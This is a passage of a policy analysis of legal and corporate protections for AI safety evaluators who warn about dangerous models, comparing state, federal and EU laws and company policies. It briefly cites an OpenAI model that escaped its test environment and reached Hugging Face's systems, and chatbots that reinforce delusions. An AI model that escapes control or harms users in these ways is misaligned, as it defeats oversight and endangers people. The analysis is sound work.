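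Neither California law clearly covers contractors. LawAI considers this a serious omission, because AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is legally an employee.

### New York, Illinois and the new safety laws

New York's general whistleblower statute is broader than California's, according to LawAI, because it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Serious harm to one person can be enough. Nadia would have a stronger case in New York, but she would still need to connect her finding to health or safety, which would be easier for an attack on a hospital than for one on a bank.

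A worker there can report to a supervisor or a public body. Before going to a public body, she normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, so it has a chance to fix the problem. If the employer retaliates and she wins in court, she can recover her job and lost pay.

New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most powerful models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An evaluator who reports a breach of those duties can then rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, so the act doesn't need its own ban on retaliation to help them. Illinois has passed a similar safety law, SB 315, and also has a general statute that protects people who report lawbreaking, so employees there should be protected in the same way. This route requires a breach, but a company can comply with every safety rule and still release a model that its evaluators consider too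 dangerous.

### Misled investors and European rules

An evaluator may also have a claim if her employer deceives investors about safety. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sarbanes-Oxley's coverage grew. Officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2014 that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

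For this law to protect her, Nadia would have to reasonably believe that the company was misleading shareholders, for example by telling them that it had found no dangerous hacking ability. She could tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, and could recover her job, back pay with interest and other losses. The law is more useful at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded, than at a company that hasn't sold shares to the public.

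The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can also pay rewards for reports of securities fraud. The Legal 500 notes that the SEC has charged two investment advisers with misrepresenting their use of AI. Hiding a dangerous test result from investors would be a different deception, but Nadia could report it through the same reward programme. She would have much less to report if the company disclosed the result to investors and launched the model anyway.

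Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. LawAI notes that it also protects family members, which SB 53 does not, and that in many San Francisco area couples, both partners work in AI. People can report internally or to an authority, and can go public in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. Remedies depend on each country's law.

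The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger can itself be a violation. Devin Kim alleged that his supervisor at xAI misrepresented a coding model to avoid European tests. An employee in Europe could now report that kind of conduct under the directive, but an evaluator in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on a European court to get her job back.

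### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a reasonable belief that there has been:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology
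- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

There is no minimum number of casualties, and Nadia would no longer have to show that the model might act without human direction. She could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Her employer couldn't use a contract to take away these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

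If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. The value of double back pay depends heavily on whether it includes shares. If Nadia earns a salary of $300,000 and is out of work for 1.1 years, she loses $330,000 in salary, which the bill would double to $660,000. If a court also counted the $440,000 in shares that would have vested during that time, she would receive $1.54 million. Gitau and colleagues say the law on unvested equity is unsettled, and want the bill to mention equity.

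An evaluator might also lose her claim by relying on the bill's six-year limit for lawsuits. The bill allows her six years to sue, or three years from when she learned the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten. But she must first complain to the Labor Department, and can sue only if it hasn't decided within 180 days. That complaint follows the procedure for airline whistleblowers, which ordinarily gives people 90 days to file.

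### Two gaps for evaluators in the federal bill

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is a particularly serious problem for evaluators. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, warn that an employee would have to deal with both the danger and the employer's response to it. An employer could cite almost any response as proof that there was nothing to report. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

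The reasonable belief standard eases this problem somewhat, because Nadia would only have to prove that she reasonably thought the response was inadequate, not that it was. But when she first delivers her finding, the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so there may be no inadequate response to report. If her manager removes her from the project that afternoon, the company can argue that her report described a danger but not an "AI violation". A second complaint, made after the company had ignored the first, would be safer, but an evaluator whose main job is to deliver the first warning needs protection from that point.

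The other gap affects people at outside testing organisations, who often test an AI company's model under an access agreement without being paid by it. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for work, so the AI company is not their employer. As worded, the bill would bar a testing firm from punishing its own staff for reporting a danger, but the AI company could still cut off the firm's access to its models. The firm might then have to lay off the person who reported the danger, for a genuine business reason.

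Gitau and colleagues propose extending protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and banning retaliation by any company that can influence that person's work. They argue that outside testers are well placed to notice when a company publishes only its favourable results or designs a test that is bound to understate a model's abilities.

They also propose fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation. A company that earns $5 billion a year could be fined $50 million, compared with $10,000 in California. Under another of their amendments, any penalty against an employee within 90 days of a report would be presumed to be retaliation unless the employer could show otherwise. This would not cover Nadia, from the earlier example, because her employer dismissed her after four months, about a month too late.

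### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Grassley's bill was still pending in early November 2026. It had gone to the Senate's health and labour committee, whose chairman received a letter supporting it from 22 organisations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block.

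In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with almost the same protections. Sayidali and colleagues credit that version with adding contractors, though the original bill already covers independent contractors. Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so the amendment may have a better chance than the original bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe lawmakers still trying to add chip export restrictions to the defence bill at the end of November. If neither version passes before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

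In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a much larger proposal with its own whistleblower section. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office says the draft would protect employees and independent contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law". The remedies, including double back pay, resemble those in Grassley's bill, but the draft would not protect someone who warned about a danger that broke no law.

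Trahan's office claimed in its *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) that the draft would turn leading state protections into national standards. This is only partly true. The draft would have protected contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, but SB 53 protects some warnings about catastrophic risks even when nobody has broken a law. For three years, the draft would also have blocked state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, which could have put parts of SB 53 at risk.

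The draft's sponsors then divided it into smaller bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven passed the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. None of the nine sections in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerns retaliation, so the June draft's protection did not carry over into the main safety bill.

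The FRONTIER Act could still help evaluators indirectly. It would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models to the federal government, including risks from models they use internally. A company that hid Nadia's finding might then be breaking federal law, and California's general statute protects employees who report such violations. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also fits her finding much better than SB 53's does, because it includes help with developing a "cyber weapon". But the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for these risks, so some of the state duties whose violations employees can now report might disappear.

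By mid-November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By the end of the month, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, will join the House in January. He has proposed federal AI whistleblower protections, so Congress is likely to return to the subject whatever happens in December.

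### Three people under each law

Suppose three people each find a problem with a model, and the companies involved have broken no law.

Marta works on the safety team of a large AI company. She finds that its model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon that could kill hundreds of people. Joel, who works on user safety at the same company, finds that its chatbot reinforces delusions in vulnerable users. He expects about twenty serious injuries a year, each in a separate incident. Farah is a contractor at an outside testing firm that has access to the company's model but receives no money from it. She makes the same discovery as Marta.

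The table assumes that each person reports the danger to an official or manager whom the law allows them to tell, and works where that law applies.

| Law or bill | Marta: help with weapons | Joel: harm to users | Farah: outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Protected | Not protected, as the harm is too small and of the wrong kind | Not protected, as she is not an employee |
| California's general statute | Not protected without a violation | Not protected without a violation | Not protected |
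| New York's general statute | Protected | Probably protected | Doubtful, as the danger comes from another company |
| US securities law | Only if a listed company misled investors | Only if a listed company misled investors | Only if her firm is a contractor of a listed company that misled investors |
| EU directive | Only if there was a breach of EU law | Only if there was a breach of EU law | Only if there was a breach of EU law |
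| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Probably protected on the same condition | Protected from her testing firm, but not from the AI company |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Not protected without a violation | Not protected without a violation | Not protected without a violation |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | No protection for reporters | No protection for reporters | No protection for reporters |

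SB 53 would not protect Joel any better if he expected 200 injuries a year instead of twenty. The injuries would still be separate incidents, and a chatbot that encourages a delusion isn't helping to make a weapon, committing a listed crime or escaping control. The law protects a warning about a possible disaster more readily than one about smaller injuries that are already happening. Yet Joel may have better evidence than Marta, since he can count users who have already been harmed.

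Farah is in the worst position, even though she and Marta found the same thing. Marta also depends on the company for her whole salary, but some laws stop it from punishing her. The company can end Farah's work by refusing to let her firm test the next model.

The FRONTIER Act would help some people in Farah's position by requiring them to report dangers, rather than by protecting them. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would have to alert the government within 72 hours of deciding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessment firm could then tell its client that the law required it to report. But the duty would apply only to licensed assessors and only to imminent catastrophic risks, and a developer might still prefer to hire a firm that rarely found such risks.

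### Should the law protect warnings about lawful dangers?

The main argument for a broad standard is that many serious AI risks break no law. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected her. SB 53 covers models that evade control, but the incident apparently caused nothing close to 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage, so the harm in an accurate warning might have been too small to qualify.

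Protecting only reports of legal violations also makes it harder to write better laws. The 22 organisations that support Grassley's bill argue that employees' disclosures, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", have given policymakers the evidence they needed to act. Without protection for such disclosures, legislators may not hear about a danger in time to ban it.

Gitau and colleagues note that courts have spent three decades interpreting the "substantial and specific danger" standard in cases involving federal employees. Courts have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. This experience should make the standard more predictable than SB 53's, but courts have had little practice applying it to estimates like Nadia's, for which there may be no record of similar accidents.

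Employers can reasonably object that a broad law could give every evaluator a possible lawsuit, because almost any adverse finding about a powerful model suggests some danger to the public. A company that wanted to replace a careless tester might have to persuade a jury that her findings were not the reason. In the Hamburg experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, whistleblower protection led many more employees, particularly the less productive ones, to report innocent employers, which gives this worry some support. A company might also respond to such a law by running fewer tests.

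However, a court could ask whether Nadia ran the tests properly, disclosed their weaknesses and reached an estimate that other competent evaluators would consider defensible. It would not have to decide whether the risk was 10% or 1%. The word "specific" should also exclude vague fears such as "AI could be disastrous", but a report that the model broke into a well-defended network in seven out of ten trials might qualify. An employer could still dismiss her for bad work if it had good evidence. Rules that require testing would make it harder for employers to avoid lawsuits by not looking for dangers.

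A narrower law doesn't prevent disputes about judgement either. Under SB 53, Nadia and her employer could spend months arguing about whether an attack would cause $1 billion in damage or only $900 million. That question is probably harder to answer than whether the danger is serious, and less relevant to whether she deserved to lose her job.

Employers have a stronger argument when it comes to trade secrets. An evaluator's report may reveal how a model works, where its safeguards fail, and even how to make a weapon. Grassley's bill would let her take it to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, not all of whom have staff who can store such material safely. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't require the officials who receive outside reports to keep them confidential. Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious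 and imminent, which would increase the risk of a leak.

Lawmakers could reduce that risk without preventing the warning. They could name one office with secure storage and technical staff to receive the full test results, and let evaluators tell other officials only the conclusion. The same rule could apply to public disclosure, since the public doesn't need to see a model's instructions for making weapons to understand that it helps people make them.

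Trade secret law would also need to change. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That exception doesn't cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law, and Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure. A company could therefore argue that Nadia lost her protection when she handed over her test logs. Extending the exception to confidential reports of serious danger would address this problem.

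Even if the law protects an evaluator, her warning needs to reach someone who can act on it. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. Nadia may therefore stay silent even if she is legally protected. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't protect the employee who reported it. Grassley's bill would protect her but wouldn't give anyone the power to stop the launch, so Congress would need to pass both.

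## How retaliation claims fare

If an employer dismisses an evaluator for a warning that the law clearly covers, she still has to file a claim on time and prove it. The most detailed American records of such claims come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report shareholder fraud. That act and Grassley's pending AI bill both borrow their procedure from the airline whistleblower law, so an AI evaluator's claim under the bill would probably follow much the same route.

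### From complaint to court

Sarbanes-Oxley claims go first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), even though they concern fraud. Moberly, in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), describes the steps:

1. The employee files a complaint. She originally had 90 days from learning of the penalty, which Congress extended to 180 days in 2010.
2. The employer has 20 days to respond. OSHA dismisses the complaint without investigating if the facts don't suggest retaliation.
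3. Otherwise, OSHA investigates and has 60 days from the filing date to issue its findings. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, it can order back pay and immediate reinstatement, even if the employer appeals.
4. Either side has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the case afresh.
5. The loser can appeal to the Labor Department's review board, and then to a federal appeals court.
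6. If the department hasn't finished within 180 days, the employee can sue in federal court instead.

Other laws have shorter deadlines. Someone who faces retaliation for raising an ordinary workplace safety concern has only 30 days to file a complaint and generally can't sue right away, according to the National Law Review. An evaluator who isn't sure which law covers her should work to the shortest deadline that might apply.

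OSHA has rarely met its deadline for investigations. The average Sarbanes-Oxley investigation took 127 days in 2005, and the average across all the laws OSHA enforces reached 279 days in early 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021) sampled investigations in the region that includes California and found that 88% had overrun the legal limit, by an average of 634 days.

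OSHA has since reduced its backlog. Pending cases were 151 days old on average in 2025, though many will take much longer to finish. The whistleblower programme shrank from 145 staff in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The administration has proposed moving 38 of the remaining staff to a new civil rights office, which would take over Sarbanes-Oxley claims.

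### Why early claims failed

Moberly collected every OSHA decision on Sarbanes-Oxley complaints from the law's first three years, and every decision by the administrative law judges up to June 2006. OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided (3.6%), and the judges in 6 of 93 (6.5%). The review board overturned three of those six, according to Accounting Today's *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation*.

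Many employees lost for reasons unrelated to their employer's motive. The table shows the most common reasons, and some decisions gave more than one.

| Reason the employee lost | OSHA (324 cases) | Judges (83 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the filing deadline | 61 | 28 |
| The law didn't cover the employer | 50 | 24 |
| The law didn't cover the report | 59 | 20 |
| The report didn't contribute to the penalty | 115 | 18 |
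| The employer would have done the same anyway | 38 | 12 |

The judges enforced the deadline strictly. In one case, the judge dismissed a late claim even though the two sides had agreed to discuss a settlement and the employer had promised not to object to a late filing. An evaluator negotiating a quiet departure should therefore file on time, even if the talks are going well.

Only four employees lost before a judge purely on whether their report had led to the penalty. Moberly calculates that employees won 55.6% of the cases in which judges had to decide this, compared with 10.7% at OSHA, and he concludes that OSHA demanded too much proof. He may be right, but the judges' figure seems to come from only nine cases. Those cases had survived every other legal objection, so they may have been unusually strong.

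### More recent results

OSHA has published outcomes for each law up to 2023. The table compares its Sarbanes-Oxley figures for 2018–2023 with those in Moberly's study.

| Outcome at OSHA | Complaints from 2002–2005 (491) | Decisions from 2018–2023 (803) |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA ruled for the employee | 13 (2.6%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settlement | 57 (11.6%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| Dismissed | 348 (70.9%) | 466 (58.0%) |
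| Employee withdrew or went to federal court | 72 (14.7%) | 172 (21.4%) |
| Arbitration | 1 (0.2%) | Not listed |

Employees now win outright even less often, but they settle more often. About one in five now either wins or settles at this stage. Nuclear workers, whose disputes are more like a safety evaluator's, did slightly better overall. OSHA ruled for them in only 2 of 159 cases between 2018 and 2023, but another 43 settled.

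### Why win rates are hard to interpret

Employees can have a low win rate even when many claims are good and the tribunal is fair, because employers may settle the strong claims before the tribunal decides them. Suppose 100 employees file claims, and 30 of them did suffer unlawful retaliation. Their employers have seen the internal emails, so they settle 24 of those 30 claims. Employers also settle six weak claims that would cost too much to fight. The tribunal decides the other 70 cases correctly, and employees win six of them, or 8.6%, even though 30% of the original claims were good.

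A settlement is not always a victory for the employee, since an employer may pay a small sum to avoid legal fees or bad publicity. In Moberly's study, about 17% of the cases that employers won at OSHA settled afterwards.

Withdrawals are just as ambiguous. Of the 92 employees who withdrew their claims before a judge ruled, 45 said they were going to federal court, while a few admitted that they couldn't prove retaliation. Moberly's totals count both groups as withdrawals, so a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean that the employee gave up. OSHA's figures for 2018–2023 list the cases that went to federal court separately, but not how those cases ended.

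A widely quoted figure is that only 3% of whistleblowing claims in British employment tribunals succeed at a hearing. *Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing* (England, 2023) estimates that about two thirds of claims settle in some way, and that employees win about a quarter of those that reach trial. This means that roughly 12 of every 100 claims go to trial and three succeed. The settlement estimate assumes that most people who withdrew their claims had reached a deal, which is plausible but uncertain.

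Empowering People Group's *Whistleblowing tribunal claims are rising* reports that none of 519 British cases succeeded at a full hearing in one recent quarter. At the usual 3% success rate, about 16 would have succeeded. The shortfall is very unlikely to be chance, and I would suspect the record-keeping before concluding that every employee had lost.

Even a good claim can be expensive to pursue. AC&Co's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review* reports that a government-commissioned review found legal costs can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. Claims nevertheless rose from 2,928 in 2023/24 to 6,842 the following year, according to the law firm Linklaters.

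### One dismissal under two tests

For example, Marta's company dismisses her three weeks after she reports her evaluation's finding that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company cites a poor review from five months earlier, which criticised her for handing in two reports late. It had dismissed two of the four other people who received the same rating.

Marta's lawyer finds an email her manager wrote two days after her finding: "We need people who want to ship." In this example, the law protects her report. The jurors believe the finding contributed to her dismissal, but they think there is a 55% chance the company would have dismissed her anyway because of the review.

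Under a but-for test, Marta has to prove that she would probably have kept her job if she hadn't reported the danger. The jurors put the chance of that at 45%, so she loses.

Under the contributing-factor test, Marta only has to prove that her report probably helped cause the dismissal. The email and the timing have persuaded the jurors of that. The company can still win, but only if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Moberly notes that the US Supreme Court has described this standard as "highly probable". A 55% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway doesn't meet that standard, so Marta wins.

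Which test applies matters most when the evidence is mixed. Marta would probably lose under either test if her manager had asked for her dismissal in writing a week before her finding, and she would probably win under either if the company had kept all four colleagues with the same rating. The old review helps the company because it predates her finding and so can't have been a response to it. A poor review from the week after would be much less convincing.

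### *Murray v. UBS*

Trevor Murray was also employed to give independent assessments. He wrote research on commercial mortgage-backed securities at the Swiss bank UBS, and alleged that bank officials had pressed him to make it more favourable to support their business. UBS dismissed him shortly after he reported the pressure to his supervisor. He sued in 2014, and a jury awarded him $903,300.

An appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury wasn't required to find that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024, holding in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* that an employee doesn't have to prove that the employer felt hostile towards him. Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent* explains that UBS could be liable even if it had dismissed Murray because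 it thought he would be happier in a job where he didn't have to certify his research.

A manager may sincerely believe that removing an evaluator is kind. Marta's manager, for example, might think the safety team has become too stressful for her since the finding. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, that belief wouldn't excuse dismissing her over the finding. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit* (2024) notes that the contributing-factor test applies to at least a dozen other federal whistleblower laws, so the decision reaches well beyond finance.

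But in February 2025, the same appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again, by two votes to one. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The appeals court held that his report "must actually cause or help cause" the dismissal (Claims Journal, 2025). Murray also lost $1.77 million that UBS would have had to pay towards his legal bills.

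Suppose Marta's manager had already decided to dismiss her, but waited a week because doing it right after her finding would look bad. The finding affected his decision but didn't help cause it. Jurors who took the original instruction literally could find for Marta, but under the appeals court's version they would have to find for the company.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's second appeal in November 2025, so he faced a new trial more than eleven years after he sued. The refusal also left the definition unsettled, because declining to hear a case doesn't endorse the lower court's decision. Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) claims that eight other federal appeals courts use the broader definition. If so, the result of a close case could depend on where the evaluator files it.

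### What arbitration and settlements hide

Many American employers require new employees to agree to resolve disputes through a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper, but hearings are usually private, so the public may never learn what the employee alleged. If Devin Kim had taken his dispute with xAI to arbitration, his detailed complaint would probably not be public.

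Congress banned forced arbitration of Sarbanes-Oxley claims in 2010, and Grassley's bill would do the same for the AI claims it covers. Moberly found only four cases that went to arbitration in the years before the ban. He suggests that an early court ruling in favour of arbitration may have discouraged employees with arbitration agreements from filing with OSHA. If so, their disputes would not appear in the official records.

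Confidential settlements hide even more because they are much more common. Moberly asked the Labor Department, which has to approve settlements of Sarbanes-Oxley claims, how much employers had paid, but it hadn't released the amounts by the time he published. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a typical employee received a month's pay or several years' worth, and it's hard for an evaluator to estimate how much a law reduces her expected loss from reporting.

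A settlement can also suppress the original warning. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, says that confidentiality terms may leave people who settle feeling unable to keep raising their concern. Accepting the money might be sensible, especially for an evaluator who has been out of work for a year. But the next evaluator wouldn't learn that the company had punished someone for a similar finding, and the public might never hear the warning about the model.

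Regulators could publish the size of settlements and the type of concern without naming anyone, provided they combined figures from several companies.

### Getting the job back

Reinstatement seems to be the best remedy for an evaluator who wants to keep working on safety. The employer must give her the seniority she would have had without the retaliation. OSHA can order reinstatement before any appeal is over, unless the employer shows that the employee is a "security risk". An AI company might well try to use this exception against an evaluator whose job requires access to dangerous models, particularly if she had shared test results with a regulator.

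Even if Marta gets her job back, she is unlikely to regain her old influence. The model she warned about may have been on sale for a year, and someone else will have designed the tests for its successor. Her manager can pay her the right salary and still consult her less. Colleagues may hesitate to put doubts in writing to someone who has just used company emails in a lawsuit. If she makes another adverse finding, managers who resent the lawsuit may dismiss it as part of the same dispute.

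This is a prediction, because so few employees win outright that there are hardly any reinstated ones to study. A judge or a settlement could improve a reinstated researcher's chances by specifying what the job includes, such as a computing budget, access to unreleased models and a place in launch reviews. An inspector could check whether the company had provided these, but not whether anyone listened to her.

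## Company policies and independent evaluation

An employer can protect an evaluator much sooner than a court can, by deciding in advance who receives her findings, who sets her pay and what a manager must do before overruling her. Several large AI companies have made written promises of this kind, and two outside groups have graded them.

### What the companies promise

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's policy was still private in late 2025, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). California's new requirement for an anonymous reporting channel may have encouraged Anthropic to publish it.

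A dash in the table means the institute gives no clear answer, so the company may still have the arrangement. The institute didn't grade Microsoft but names it as a company that publishes annual whistleblowing statistics.

| Company | Published policy | Anonymous reporting | Route to the board | Non-disparagement terms | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, through its Integrity Line | Yes, for some reports | Only in mutual agreements | None found |
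| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, and investigators can reply | No separate route found | Renounced in severance agreements in 2024 | None found |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | – | Separate channel for reports about executives | Says they can't block safety reports | None found |
| Meta | No, only a summary | Yes, at least for harassment | No separate route found | Enforces one against a former director | None found |
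| xAI | No | – | No separate route found | – | None found |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | Annual statistics |

xAI said in 2025 that it had a private policy, which applied only to its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025).

An evaluator who is deciding whether to report a concern can read how to file it, but the company doesn't publish how many of her colleagues have filed one, what it changed as a result, or whether those colleagues still work there. She has to guess the chance of retaliation from rumours and the few cases that reach the newspapers.

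The companies say less about equity than about criticism. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses can restrict some public statements, but not reports to managers or regulators. Its 2024 exit agreements had put departing employees' vested shares at risk, yet it didn't choose the survey answer stating that it had a written policy never to enforce such clauses against safety disclosures, whether by suing or by withholding equity.

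### How a published policy would treat Nadia

Suppose Nadia's employer had adopted OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In it, OpenAI asks staff to report anything that could create "a serious health or safety risk to our customers, society, or OpenAI". OpenAI also told the institute that the policy covers pressure to suppress concerns, as well as credible safety concerns that may not involve breaking a specific rule. On paper, Nadia could warn about a danger that is lawful, and most American whistleblower laws don't protect such warnings. The policy also covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

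Nadia's warning might still be put in the wrong category. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which the company has since replaced, treated reports of misconduct separately from "concerns about business or policy decisions". This separation is sensible, since an investigator of expense fraud can add little to a debate about strategy. But launching a model is also a business decision, so a company could file her warning under that heading and acknowledge it without investigating.

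OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and provide an update within 30. Nadia found the problem three weeks before launch, so the company could keep both promises and still send its first update after the model was released.

These policies are weakest in the months after a report. The institute checked whether companies promise to monitor for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation ends, and none of the nine received any points. An evaluator is likely to need help during this period, because a manager can wait until the next review or budget round to retaliate. OpenAI's survey answer also didn't list former employees among the people its policy protects, so the policy offers little reassurance to an evaluator worried about her references.

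Employees also have to know about a good policy to benefit from it. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI employees who want to raise concerns, says it has evidence that many of them don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. AIWI has an interest in saying this because it campaigns for companies to publish these policies, but the claim is plausible, since the latest version of OpenAI's policy, for example, is 13 pages long.

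### What the outside scores measure

The institute scored each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether it protects honest mistakes and whether reporters can appeal. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The ranking of the top three means very little because it depends on how the items are weighted. The average gives equal weight to five groups of items, and if each item counted equally instead, all three would score about 5.8 or 5.9.

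A zero can mean that a company has no protection or that it hasn't told anyone about it. Where the institute relied on survey answers, it had to trust the company. For example, OpenAI said that its policy fully protects reports to outsiders when internal channels fail. The question gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outsiders, but OpenAI's note mentioned only government agencies. The institute gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 for protecting disclosures to the media, which seems more accurate than OpenAI's own answer.

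Seven outside experts then graded each company on governance and accountability, though not every expert graded every area. For these grades, they could consider how the companies had behaved as well as what the companies had written. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

Meta's policy scored only a point below Anthropic's, so much of the gap between their grades comes from Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams. Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. After she wrote a memoir, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting it or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. She wasn't a safety evaluator, but an evaluator who had signed the same terms could face the same penalty for calling a launch reckless.

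These records depend on who goes public and when. The institute stopped collecting evidence six days before Devin Kim sued xAI, so its latest assessment omits the most detailed allegation of retaliation against anyone doing safety work at an AI company. Google's record, however, includes a sales employee's claim of retaliation that a judge later dismissed. The institute found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that employees are treated well or that they are afraid to speak up, and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this.

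A survey of each company's staff would be more informative. The institute's standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff say they can raise safety concerns without fear. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have narrowly missed that threshold in 2015, when 68% of its respondents said something similar, but it published the figure, so outsiders could criticise it.

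In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal without developing new practices.

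The paper measures whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly. The wording still matters to an evaluator because it determines what her finding obliges anyone to do. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. If Nadia's employer has promised only to consider a pause, it can accept everything in her report, consider a pause briefly and launch on schedule, and she would have no broken promise to report.

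Several company frameworks also measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models. A researcher could prove that her company's model is dangerous and still fail to stop its launch if a rival had already released a similar one.

### Separating evaluators from the launch

A company can help protect an evaluator by having her report to someone outside the product organisation, so that a manager who needs the product to launch cannot move her to another team or take away her computing budget. Kim's dispute with his supervisor suggests why this is useful.

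This separation seems to be uncommon. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on whether they had a senior executive responsible for risk, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role without giving details. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

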